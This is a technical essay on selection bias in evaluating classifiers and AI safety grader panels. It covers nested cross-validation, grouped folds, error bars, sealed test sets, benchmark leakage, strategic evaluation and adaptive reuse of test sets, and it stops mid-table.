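The argument for rerunning all the tuning inside each outer fold applies to any kind of model the labels tune. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, start from the fact that cross-validation can score any training algorithm, meaning any rule that turns a set of labelled samples into one well-defined classifier. One such rule is to try every setting, keep the one with the lowest cross-validation error, and refit it on all the data. An analyst can therefore cross-validate this rule like any other, and there are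 two loops only because the rule already contains one. A safety team's tuning procedure also counts as such a rule if the team can write it down and rerun it on part of its labels.

### What happens without the outer loop

Varma and Simon measured the bias on at least 1,000 generated data sets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features. The features were unrelated to the class, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They tuned two methods, shrunken centroids and a support vector machine with two adjustable settings. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the nearer of two class averages, after pulling both towards the overall average by an adjustable amount. For each data set, they kept the settings with the lowest cross-validation error and tested the resulting classifier on 20,000 fresh samples.

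The lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, although neither could do better than chance. It was below 30% in about a fifth of the data sets. Experts had made similar mistakes. Varma and Simon note that the original paper on shrunken centroids chose the amount of shrinkage partly by the error on the test set.

They then added an outer loop that left out one sample at a time and repeated the whole search on the other 39. This removed the optimism but made the error estimates slightly too high. The average estimate for shrunken centroids rose to 54.2%. On data where ten features really differed between the classes, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%.

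Varma and Simon attribute the overshoot to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that cannot explain the result on random data, where more training does not help. A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample gives its class 19 samples and the other class 20. The average of 19 is slightly noisier, so it tends to lie slightly farther from the omitted sample, which makes the classifier more likely to choose the wrong class. A team can avoid this by giving every fold the same share of unsafe responses. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) uses nested cross-validation with folds balanced by class.

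Cawley and Talbot found the same bias on more realistic data, using a classifier, kernel ridge regression, with only two settings to tune. On 13 benchmark data sets, they compared choosing the settings once on all the data with choosing them afresh in every fold. The estimated error was lower on all 13 when they chose the settings once, and on 11 the gap was more than twice its standard error. The table shows five of the data sets. Its last column gives the difference between the best and worst of three properly tuned classifiers, taken from a separate comparison.

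| Data set | Error, tuned once on all data | Error, retuned in every fold | Gap | Best to worst of three classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.28% | 27.47% | 1.19 points | 0.22 points |
| Thyroid | 3.74% | 4.28% | 0.54 points | 0.45 points |
| German credit | 24.00% | 24.22% | 0.22 points | 0.18 points |
| Banana | 10.36% | 10.50% | 0.14 points | 0.20 points |
| Ringnorm | 1.57% | 1.61% | 0.04 points | 2.79 points |

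On seven of the 13 data sets, the gap is larger than the difference between the classifiers. A researcher who tuned a favourite method on all the data, but tuned its rivals inside the outer folds, could therefore rank the wrong classifier first.

Cawley and Talbot showed that a shortcut common in their field can make one classifier falsely appear better than others. The shortcut was to tune a classifier on only the first five of a benchmark's 100 random splits, then use the median settings for all 100. With proper tuning, the three classifiers they compared had average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, which is no real difference. When they used the shortcut for kernel ridge regression alone, its average rank improved to 1.23 and its lead became statistically significant.

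Reusing test items was only part of the reason the shortcut made the error look too low. It still did so on synthetic data with separate test items for every split, because the median of five tuned settings is steadier than the single tuned setting a real user would have. The shortcut understated the error most when the tuning was least reliable. A safety team would make the same mistake if it computed its score with the average of the weights from five tuning runs but deployed the weights from a single run.

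### A panel with 200 labels and five outer folds

Suppose that 40 of the team's 200 labelled responses are unsafe. The team must choose weights for four off-the-shelf graders and a threshold above which their weighted average counts as "unsafe". It decides in advance to use the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those with a false-safe rate of at most 10%. It then splits the responses into five outer folds of 40, each with eight unsafe responses.

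In the first round, the team sets fold 1 aside and splits the other 160 responses into five inner folds of 32. It fits the weights on 128 responses and computes the panel's probabilities for the remaining 32. It repeats this for each inner fold, so that each of the 160 responses gets a probability from weights fitted without its label. It uses these 160 probabilities to choose the threshold, then refits the weights on all 160 responses and uses the panel to label fold 1.

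| Task | Labels used | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fit temporary weights | Four of the five inner folds, in rotation | 128 |
| Choose the threshold | All inner folds, with out-of-fold probabilities | 160 |
| Fit the round's final weights | All inner folds | 160 |
| Score the round's panel | The outer fold | 40 |
| Fit the deployed panel | All labelled responses | 200 |

The inner folds matter because weights separate safe from unsafe responses slightly better on the responses used to fit them than on new ones. A threshold chosen on those fitted probabilities might therefore meet the 10% limit on the fitted responses but not on new ones. With four weights the effect is small, and the team could reasonably skip the inner folds. The panel might be slightly worse, but the score would still be fair, since the team didn't use fold 1 to fit the weights or choose the threshold.

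After five rounds, every response has a verdict from a panel tuned without its label. Suppose the panels get 37, 36, 38, 35 and 36 responses right, for a total of 182 out of 200. The team then reports 91% accuracy instead of the 94% it found by searching and scoring on the same labels. For the false-safe rate, it should add up the counts across folds before dividing, because one mistake among a fold's eight unsafe responses moves that fold's rate by 12.5 points. If the panels miss six of the 40 unsafe responses, the rate is 15%. This is evidence that the team's rule may not meet the 10% limit on new responses, even though the chosen threshold met it in every round.

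The team runs the rule once more on all 200 responses and deploys the resulting panel rather than any of these five, as *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (2003) advises for medical classifiers. The 91% is therefore the rule's score. A simulation study, *Estimating misclassification error* (2012), warns against treating a cross-validated score as the score of one particular trained classifier.

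A grader that learns from the labels takes more work. If its prompt quotes labelled examples, the team needs 160 verdicts in each outer round from prompts that quote only the other inner folds, and 40 more for the outer fold. That makes 1,000 calls over five rounds, compared with 200 for a fixed grader. A fine-tuned grader needs six training runs per round, or 36 including those for the final panel. If this is too much work, the team might instead correct the score statistically, for example with SIREN, which researchers have compared directly with nested cross-validation.

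### Reusing stored verdicts

When the candidates are fixed in advance, a team can nest the choice among them as cheaply as it can nest the fitting of weights. Suppose that $C$ finished graders have each labelled the same $n$ responses. Let $s_{ci}$ be 1 if grader $c$ is right about response $i$, and 0 otherwise. For each outer fold $F_k$, the team picks the grader that does best on the other folds,

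$$\hat c_k=\arg\max_c \sum_{i\notin F_k}s_{ci},$$

and the nested score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\sum_{i\in F_k}s_{\hat c_k i}.$$

Both steps only look up stored numbers. Wainer and Cawley (2021), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, present nested cross-validation as a short program whose innermost step trains a model. A finished grader needs no training, so this step is unnecessary. The inner folds are also unnecessary, because a grader's average score over equal-sized inner folds is the same as its average over all the responses in them. With 16 graders, 200 responses and five folds in each loop, running the program as written would request 13,000 verdicts. The stored table requires only 3,200, which the team had to collect anyway to compare the graders.

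The next table gives an invented example with three grader prompts. Each fold has 40 responses, and the entries count correct verdicts.

| Prompt | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 36 | 35 | 37 | 37 | 183 |
| B | 34 | 38 | 37 | 36 | 36 | 181 |
| C | 36 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 34 | 179 |

Prompt A has the highest score on the full set, with 183 correct verdicts, or 91.5%. Without fold 1, where A did especially well, B leads by 147 to 145, so the team scores B on that fold and it gets 34 correct. A leads in the other four rounds and gets 36, 35, 37 and 37 correct on the held-out folds. The nested total is 179, or 89.5%. The team still deploys A but reports 89.5%.

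*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) objects to nesting the choice between whole classification methods because it takes an enormous amount of computation and because the result, an average over different methods, is hard to interpret. Reusing stored verdicts avoids that computation. The average still has a clear meaning, since it describes the performance of the rule "use whichever prompt does best on the labels". If a different prompt wins in almost every round, the candidates are probably too close for 200 labels to separate.

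The shortcut assumes that nobody wrote or revised the candidates after studying all 200 responses, because such candidates would carry information about every fold.

### Items that must share a fold

Cross-validation imitates new data only if the held-out items are new in the same way as the items the panel will face later. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Confidence Manifold*, where they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a language model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Their main data set pairs correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions. They kept all answers to one question in the same fold so that a probe could not benefit from having seen the question in training. In a check with five phrasings of every answer, a probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.998 on its training answers and 0.926 on rephrased answers to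 unseen questions.

The same precaution applies to variants of a harmful prompt. Suppose the 200 responses come from 40 prompts with five variants each. If the team assigns responses to five folds at random, more than 99% of the held-out responses will have at least one other variant of the same prompt among the remaining 160. In the extreme case, a grader gets all five variants right or all five wrong, so the 200 labels are worth only 40 independent ones. If 16 graders each had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, the best scorer would then look about 7 points too accurate. Random folds would remove little of this bias, because a grader that was lucky on the 160 responses would also be lucky on the held-out variants of the same prompts. Keeping all five variants of a prompt in the same fold removes the bias.

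Testing AILuminate's graders would require holding out whole chatbots. Otherwise, tuning the weights and thresholds to one chatbot's standard way of refusing could inflate the score. Attack templates create a similar problem. If a template asks the chatbot to answer as a fictional character, the panel may learn how to grade that kind of fiction. When items from the same template appear in both the training and test folds, the score measures how well the panel handles familiar attacks. Measuring how well it handles a new one requires holding out the whole template.

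If both the chatbots and the attacks will be new, the team must hold out both at once. Suppose the data covers five chatbots and five attack templates, with eight responses for each combination. To score one combination, the team tunes on the 128 responses from the 16 combinations that share neither its chatbot nor its template. It leaves out the 64 responses that share only one of the two. After 25 rounds, every response has a score. Each panel learns from less data than the deployed one, so the estimate will probably be a little pessimistic.

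### Two recent applications

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used nested cross-validation on a scale few safety teams would need. They predicted 484 outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, such as school suspensions and household income, from data collected between birth and age nine. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, with five outer and five inner folds. The full run took 959 hours of computing, done in parallel over about four days.

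The median $R^2$ was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average. For 31% of the outcomes it was zero or negative. Selection bias explains part of this pattern. The candidates always included a model that predicts the average, so an $R^2$ of about zero was always available. For these outcomes, another model usually did slightly better on the inner folds, was selected, and then did no better than the average on the outer fold. In the worst case, predicting whether a teenager's friends had tried certain drugs, the selected models had an $R^2$ of −1.01, about twice the squared error of predicting the average. Without the outer loop, the researchers would have reported the selected models' inner scores.

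Cantrell and colleagues repeatedly refined their data preparation and the ranges of their settings by looking at results. No code reran those decisions inside the folds, so the outer loop could not fully account for them. They therefore did all this work on half of their 4,242 families and kept the other half for a single later run. A team that rewrites its grading policy after reading disagreements has the same problem.

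Nesting changed the scores little in Cho and colleagues' study of correctness signals. They tried ten values for the number of dimensions a probe uses. The area under the curve was 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without for Qwen2-7B, and 0.788 with and 0.761 without for GPT-2-Large. They concluded that their choice of settings had not inflated the results.

The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. The scores without nesting came from a fixed choice of eight dimensions, not from the best of the ten, so they contained little of the selection bias that nesting is meant to remove. Scores also varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between folds. A separate test on Qwen2-7B provides better evidence. The best of eight dimension counts scored 0.929 and the fixed choice of eight dimensions scored 0.924, so reporting the best would have added only 0.005. Such a small difference is plausible with a handful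 of very similar options and 817 questions, and a team with a similar search can expect a similarly small correction.

Cho and colleagues grouped their outer folds by question but not their inner ones. The inner loop may therefore have picked a slightly worse number of dimensions, but the outer score remains fair.

### Choosing a panel and reporting its accuracy

Wainer and Cawley argue that nesting is usually unnecessary for choosing a classifier. Cawley also co-wrote the earlier warning about selection bias. They compared nested cross-validation with a flat version, in which a single loop both chooses the settings and supplies the score. They split each of 115 data sets in half six times, used each method to choose an algorithm on one half, and measured the chosen algorithm's accuracy on the other half.

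The two methods chose the same algorithm 71% of the time from three strong candidates, and 62% of the time from all 12. When they disagreed, the difference in accuracy was usually too small to matter. Wainer and Cawley judged this by comparing the difference with the nested estimate's error in predicting accuracy on the other half, typically about 0.4 points.

This is good evidence about choosing an algorithm, but it has limits. Each algorithm had only one to three settings, and Wainer and Cawley are less confident about algorithms with many more. Cawley and Talbot had tried a version of their classifier with a separate setting for every input variable. On heart disease data, it did better than the simple version on the cross-validation criterion, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. Flat scores can also distort a ranking. Flat cross-validation ranked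 gradient boosting first on average over the 115 data sets, while nested cross-validation ranked it third. Wainer and Cawley therefore do not recommend using flat scores to show that one algorithm is better than another.

They also agree that the flat score overestimates accuracy, so their result does not help a team that has to report accuracy. For the four graders, the outer loop does not affect which panel the team deploys, because the rule runs on all 200 labels either way. It changes only the reported accuracy, which fell from 94% to 91% in the earlier example.

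Selection bias returns if the team uses nested scores to choose between rules for fitting weights. Suppose it computes a nested score for each of ten rules and reports the highest. That score is biased upward because the team used the same labels to compute the scores and to pick the best one. To avoid this, the team must also choose between the ten rules inside the outer folds, which takes little compute when the verdicts are stored.

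### Error bars around the nested score

An accuracy of 91% on 200 independent responses has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. Holding out only a single fold of 40 would raise that to 4.5 points, which is a practical reason to rotate the folds. But 2.0 points is too small for a cross-validated score. The 200 verdicts are not independent, because each label helps to fit the panels that judge other responses.

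Bates and colleagues show where the usual calculation fails. With $n$ items in $K$ equal folds, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[a_1+\left(\frac{n}{K}-1\right)a_2+\left(n-\frac{n}{K}\right)a_3\right],$$

where $a_1$ is the variance of one item's error, $a_2$ is the covariance between two items in the same fold, and $a_3$ is the covariance between items in different folds. The usual standard error keeps only $a_1$. With 200 items and five folds, the formula multiplies $a_2$ by 39 and $a_3$ by 160. If both covariances are just 0.5% of $a_1$, the true variance is already twice the usual estimate.

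In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times wider. With 100 observations and 20 variables, the miss rate was 14% to 18%. A panel with 200 labels and four weights has far more data per fitted number, so its intervals are probably less misleading, though a threshold that jumps between rounds could make them worse.

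Earlier work proved that a single run of cross-validation gives no unbiased estimate of its own variance, so no formula can fully correct the interval from one run. Bates and colleagues instead split the data repeatedly and compare the cross-validation estimate from most of the data with the error on the part left out. In their simulations, this brought the miss rates much closer to 10%. Cantrell and colleagues considered the method but kept the standard intervals, because another layer of loops was impractical for hundreds of outcomes and they expected the standard approximation to be reasonable for their data.

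The extra layer is practical for a team with stored grader outputs. With ten folds and the 200 random splits that Bates and colleagues used, the team would run its tuning rule about 20,000 times. Each run fits a few small regressions, so the calculation needs modest computing time and no new grader calls. But Bates and colleagues did not study procedures that tune settings inside each fit, so the team should first check the intervals on simulated labels. If the folds hold out whole chatbots, the number of chatbots also limits the precision, and 200 responses from five chatbots provide little information about how much accuracy would vary on a sixth.

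## Keeping a test set untouched when the model cannot be refitted

Nested cross-validation requires rerunning the whole tuning procedure on parts of the data. This is possible for a panel of four graders, but usually not for a frontier model. Its developer cannot afford to train it five or ten times, and the staff cannot repeat their decisions as if they had never seen the scores. An audit before release also concerns one particular system, not the procedure that produced it. These are good reasons to replace the outer loop with a set of test items that nobody on the development side has touched.

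If the test items are new, and neither they nor any scores on them influenced training, the model is as fixed as an off-the-shelf grader and doesn't need to be retrained. Retraining would be necessary only if earlier scores on the same items had shaped the model. What the developers already know about the items is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost of training.

### What a fixed prompt changes

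Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, argue against nested cross-validation when social scientists use language models to label texts, a task very close to grading chatbot responses. They accept that selection bias can occur without training. But nested cross-validation was designed for models whose parameters change with the training folds, and a fixed prompt, run without randomness, gives an item the same prediction whichever fold it is in. They therefore conclude that nesting brings less benefit here and recommend dividing the labels once into three parts.

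| Stage | Share of the labels | Example with 200 labels | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 10–20% | 30 | Reads errors and rewrites prompts freely |
| Select | 40–60% | 120 | Scores a frozen list of prompts and keeps the best |
| Evaluate | 20–30% | 50 | Scores the chosen prompt |

The guide's example shows why the Explore stage needs so much freedom. A model rated how specific students' study goals were, and its ratings were compared with an expert's on ten conversations. Agreement was 0.222, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The model had rated seven of the ten goals too high, and its explanations showed that it was also giving credit for being measurable and actionable. After several revisions of the prompt, agreement reached 0.894. Much of that gain is probably real, because a misunderstood definition would cause errors on any data. But under the guide's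 rule, 0.894 is a development score, so the reported score has to come from other conversations.

Fang and colleagues are right that a fixed prompt leaves nothing to refit, but the choice among prompts can still change from fold to fold. An outer loop over stored verdicts scores that choice without running the model again. When labels are scarce, a team could use 30 to write its prompts, freeze the list, and then run the nested calculation on the other 170. At a true accuracy of 90%, the usual standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for the 50 labels in the Evaluate stage. However, the nested score describes the rule for choosing a prompt, not the chosen prompt.

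### Prompts written after their authors saw the scores

Freezing the list is essential. Suppose a grader prompt grades 180 of 200 responses correctly. Its author reads the 20 mistakes and adds instructions to fix them. A few of these instructions are useful in general, but most fit only one response, such as a rule that a story naming a certain cleaning product is safe. The author does this once more, then runs the nested calculation on all three versions. The figures below are invented, and each fold has 40 responses.

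| Prompt | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Total | On 200 fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 35 | 180 | 180 |
| Version 2 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 38 | 36 | 186 | 182 |
| Version 3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 39 | 37 | 190 | 182 |

Whichever fold the author sets aside, version 3 has the highest score on the other four. It is therefore selected every time, and the nested score is 190 out of 200, or 95%. On fresh responses, version 3 scores 91%. The outer loop keeps one fold's labels out of the choice among versions, but the text of version 3 already contains information from every fold.

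*Machine learning for medical imaging* calls this problem "overfitting by observer". Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I Tried a Bunch of Things*, produced it on purpose with recordings of electrical brain activity. Their classifiers had to tell whether a person had seen one digit or two, but the researchers had shuffled the labels, so no classifier could truly beat chance. In one experiment, they chose the best of 40 fixed settings by cross-validation. The chosen setting's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.516 on the data used to choose it and 0.500 on data they had held back.

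In a second experiment, a program evolved the candidates over 400 generations. It weighted 64 frequency bands in ten different ways, kept the weighting with the best cross-validated score, and varied it at random to make the next ten. The final cross-validated score was significantly above chance in all 16 repetitions. On the locked data, only one of the 16 was significant, about as many as a 5% significance level produces by luck. Cross-validation within each generation did not protect against overfitting, because the program built each new generation from the weighting that scored best on all the development data.

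Nesting would still work here if the program ran all 400 generations again inside each outer fold. The same holds for software that evolves grader prompts. With 20 generations of ten prompts, five rounds on 160 responses each would add 160,000 grader verdicts, a large but feasible number. A human prompt writer cannot start afresh in each fold, because people cannot forget the responses they have read. A large team could give five writers four of the five folds each and score every writer's prompt on the fold that writer never saw, but somebody would still have to write the final prompt.

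### Freezing the system and scoring it once

When no one can rerun the development, the alternative is a sealed test set with strict rules for its use.

1. Write down how to calculate the score, including the metrics, any exclusions and the pass mark.
2. Freeze the system, meaning the model version, system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings. Freeze the graders, their prompts and their thresholds too.
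3. Draw the sealed items from the kind of use that the score should describe. People outside the development team should collect and label them.
4. Score the system once and report the result, whatever it is.
5. Move the items to the development set, where the team may read every error and use it to improve the next version.
6. Draw new sealed items before scoring that version.

Scoring once can include repeated runs if the team planned them in advance. Fang and colleagues recommend repeated runs for models with random outputs, and average the results. This reduces the noise from the outputs but not from the choice of prompts, since five runs on 50 prompts still cover only 50 prompts.

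Some evaluators of AI capabilities already separate development data from test data. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked evaluators to repair a model's avoidable failures on a development set, check whether the repairs carried over to a test set, and watch for overfitting. AILuminate applies a similar idea on a larger scale with its hidden prompts and reserves.

The order of freezing and sampling also matters. *External validation of machine learning models* (Gallitto, Englert and colleagues, 2025) proposes that medical researchers publish the finished model, with all its weights and data processing, before they collect the validation data, so that nobody can have tuned the model to those data. A company that is unwilling to publish its weights or graders can still draw the test items after the freeze.

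### The cost in labels

A sealed set of 50 responses gives a 95% interval of about ±8 percentage points around an accuracy of 90%. If a fifth of the responses are unsafe, the false-safe rate is based on ten responses, and a single mistake on those changes it by ten points. Varoquaux (2017) warns in *Cross-validation failure* that 100 samples leave error bars of about ±10% in brain imaging.

To estimate a false-safe rate near 10% to within ±5 points, a team needs roughly

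$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.10\times 0.90}{0.05^2}\approx 140$$

unsafe responses. That means about 700 labels if a fifth of the responses are unsafe, and about 7,000 if only 2% are. The bill comes again with every release. The old labels are not wasted, since each used set enlarges the development set, but a team that releases four versions a year needs four sealed sets.

When the whole procedure can be rerun, nested cross-validation needs fewer labels than a single held-out test set and is just as fair. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that both methods gave accuracies close to the true 50% on pure noise, with samples of 20 to 1,000. *Predicting recovery following stroke* describes nesting as using several locked test sets instead of one. Because nesting produces a score from every label, a team that cannot nest must collect new labels to reach the same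 precision.

With a fixed budget, Gallitto and colleagues decide during data collection when to stop developing the model, by tracking how its performance grows with the amount of training data. Development ends when more data would barely improve the model, or when the remaining budget is only just large enough for a conclusive validation. They tested this rule on four data sets with more than 3,000 participants in total. For a panel of four fixed graders with four weights, the rule would probably end tuning early, because a few hundred labels are plenty for four weights. A safety team would have to change the rule's target from showing that a model predicts better than nothing to getting a narrow interval around an error rate.

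### When the scores come back to the developers

A test set can influence development even if no model trains on it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used 200 harmful test prompts and excluded them by ID from the training and validation data, but it warns that the researchers had evaluated earlier runs on the same prompts. If those results influenced later runs, the test set had become part of development. Few papers disclose such reuse, and readers cannot detect it from a description of the data splits.

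Even if the developer draws new items for every attempt, choosing which attempt to report can bias the result. A grader panel with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 9% chance of reaching a 93% pass mark on 200 responses by luck. If the developer makes no real improvement but tries five fresh sets, the chance of at least one pass is nearly 40%. The highest of the five scores is biased upward even though each score is unbiased on its own. The developer therefore has to report every sealed score, including the failures.

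Selective reporting can also affect a benchmark with constantly changing prompts. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots, and published only the strongest. They also point out that sealed prompts are harder to protect from an AI developer than exam questions are from students, who remember little of an exam. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's servers sends the developer the full text of every prompt, which it can store. Unless testing is double-blind, a sealed set may therefore stop being secret after its first use. Truong and colleagues recommend publishing what a benchmark measures and how its creators validated it, while hiding the items and replacing them regularly.

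### Test items in the training data

Sealed items are also useless if the model has already trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four public base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test set. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or context, and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

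By this strict rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval (programming), 85.4% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8K (school mathematics). In one case it copied a typo. MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8% of HumanEval, while the other two models leaked less than 10% of it. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over the 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

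| Model | Original average | Average with leaked items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when the scores are adjusted for leakage. This is strong evidence of leakage, but the adjusted scores are poor estimates of ability because they assume that a model would have failed every leaked item without having seen it. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.66%, yet only 3.7% of the problems remain after the leaked ones are removed, so it solved all of those. On GSM8K it solved about 86% of the remaining problems, compared with 91% of the full set. However, ERNIE may also have memorised some of the remaining problems without reciting them, and the researchers say that finding no leaks does not prove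 that the training data were clean. Newly written problems would measure ability better than any adjustment.

The study also looked at agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which withholds its grading tests from an agent during a task. One task asks for a four-part harmony but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the grading test checks. An automatic judge counted 9 of 63 tasks on which the model, while solving them normally, stated rules found only in the grading tests, compared with one task for its predecessor. Withholding tests during a task is therefore no substitute for keeping them out of the training data.

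Another check is to change familiar tasks. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after changes to the requirements or the starting code, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the originals would explain these drops, but they would also occur if the changes made the tasks harder.

### Hidden tasks and narrow preparation

A developer can prepare for a benchmark without seeing its items by working only on the kinds of task it covers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game. An evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society but knows only some of them. A developer, who may know others, builds the model that it expects to score best. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks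 at random from a hidden list, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might be on that list. Society benefits most when the developer's guess about the hidden list matches society's priorities.

The advantage fades as the developer sees more of the list. Suppose that $N$ tasks matter, the evaluator reveals $k$ of them in each round, and the developer's first guess is a good one. After $t$ rounds, society's loss from narrow preparation is at most

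$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N},$$

where $B$ is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, the limit is about $0.36B$ after ten rounds. The loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the formula stops being informative after about 33 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier, since their variance is roughly proportional to $1/k$.

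Truong and colleagues propose continually changing what the benchmark covers, guided by incident reports and audits of its gaps. New questions on the same topics would not be enough. They simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks and eight skills, using the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. At first, the evaluator knew only tasks that used four of the skills. Without new coverage, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of the benchmark towards a gap in each round, the loss peaked and then fell. The simulated developer optimises perfectly for its beliefs, so the simulation tests the logic of their model, not how real companies behave. In a safety audit, a sealed set of last year's jailbreaks can therefore give an unbiased score for last year's risks and still miss the attacks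 that users face now.

### Private test sets and saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found that private test sets did not keep benchmarks useful for longer. They studied 60 text benchmarks and called one saturated when its scores could no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index compares the highest score, $s_1$, with the fifth highest, $s_5$:

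$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right],$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. The 56 public and four private benchmarks had similar scores on the index. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated, although the trend with age alone was not statistically significant.

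Four private benchmarks are too few to show that privacy has no effect. If two of the four were saturated, a 95% interval for the true share among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. The count of 29 also depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark with $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. For a benchmark with 1,000 items and scores of 95% and 92%, their index is about 0.79, which is high, but with the ordinary standard error it would be below 0.001. When they recalculated the index with the ordinary standard error, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same one of the five saturation bands.

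Saturation is different from selection bias. If five excellent models all truly score 98%, a sealed benchmark will be saturated, but every score on it will be fair. A benchmark can also separate models clearly only because one developer has tuned to it. The finding is therefore a reason not to expect one sealed set to last, but it is not an argument against using sealed sets to remedy selection bias. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden subsets. In slides for the conference, Akhtar and Reuel add that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may be especially vulnerable, because regulators often cannot update them as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

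## The case that reusing a test set does little harm

If reusing a test set did little harm, developers would not need a new sealed one for every model version. Although reuse can in theory make scores misleading very quickly, tests on new data have found little of this damage in image classifiers, which researchers have tuned on the same few test sets for years.

### What the theory allows

If a developer chooses $k$ models in advance and scores them on $n$ test items, the largest error among the scores is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, as in the earlier calculation for grader panels. If earlier scores influence later models (adaptive reuse), the largest error can reach $\sqrt{k/n}$.

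*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that produces the larger error. The attacker has to guess $n$ hidden yes-or-no labels and knows nothing about them.

1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses and note their scores.
2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority answer of the remaining lists.
4. Submit these majority answers as the final list.

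On average, a list that beat 50% is right about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ more often than chance. The majority vote adds up the small advantages of about $k/2$ such lists, so the final list has an accuracy of roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(0.56\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

on the test set, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,000 labels and 400 lists, this is 57%. Simply choosing the best of the 400 lists would give about 52.3%. On fresh labels, both would score 50%.

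Honest analysts can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 random features unrelated to its label. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier by vote. It scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validating the correlations would not have helped, because the analyst would still have scored the final classifier on data used to choose its features.

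### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which had been heavily used for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and scored existing classifiers on 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

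A drop like this could mean that researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old images, or that the new images were harder. Later classifiers came out of more rounds of tuning, so if tuning caused the drop, they should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the classifiers' ranking hardly changed.

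| Classifier | Old test set | New test set | Drop | Drop in $\Phi^{-1}$(accuracy) |
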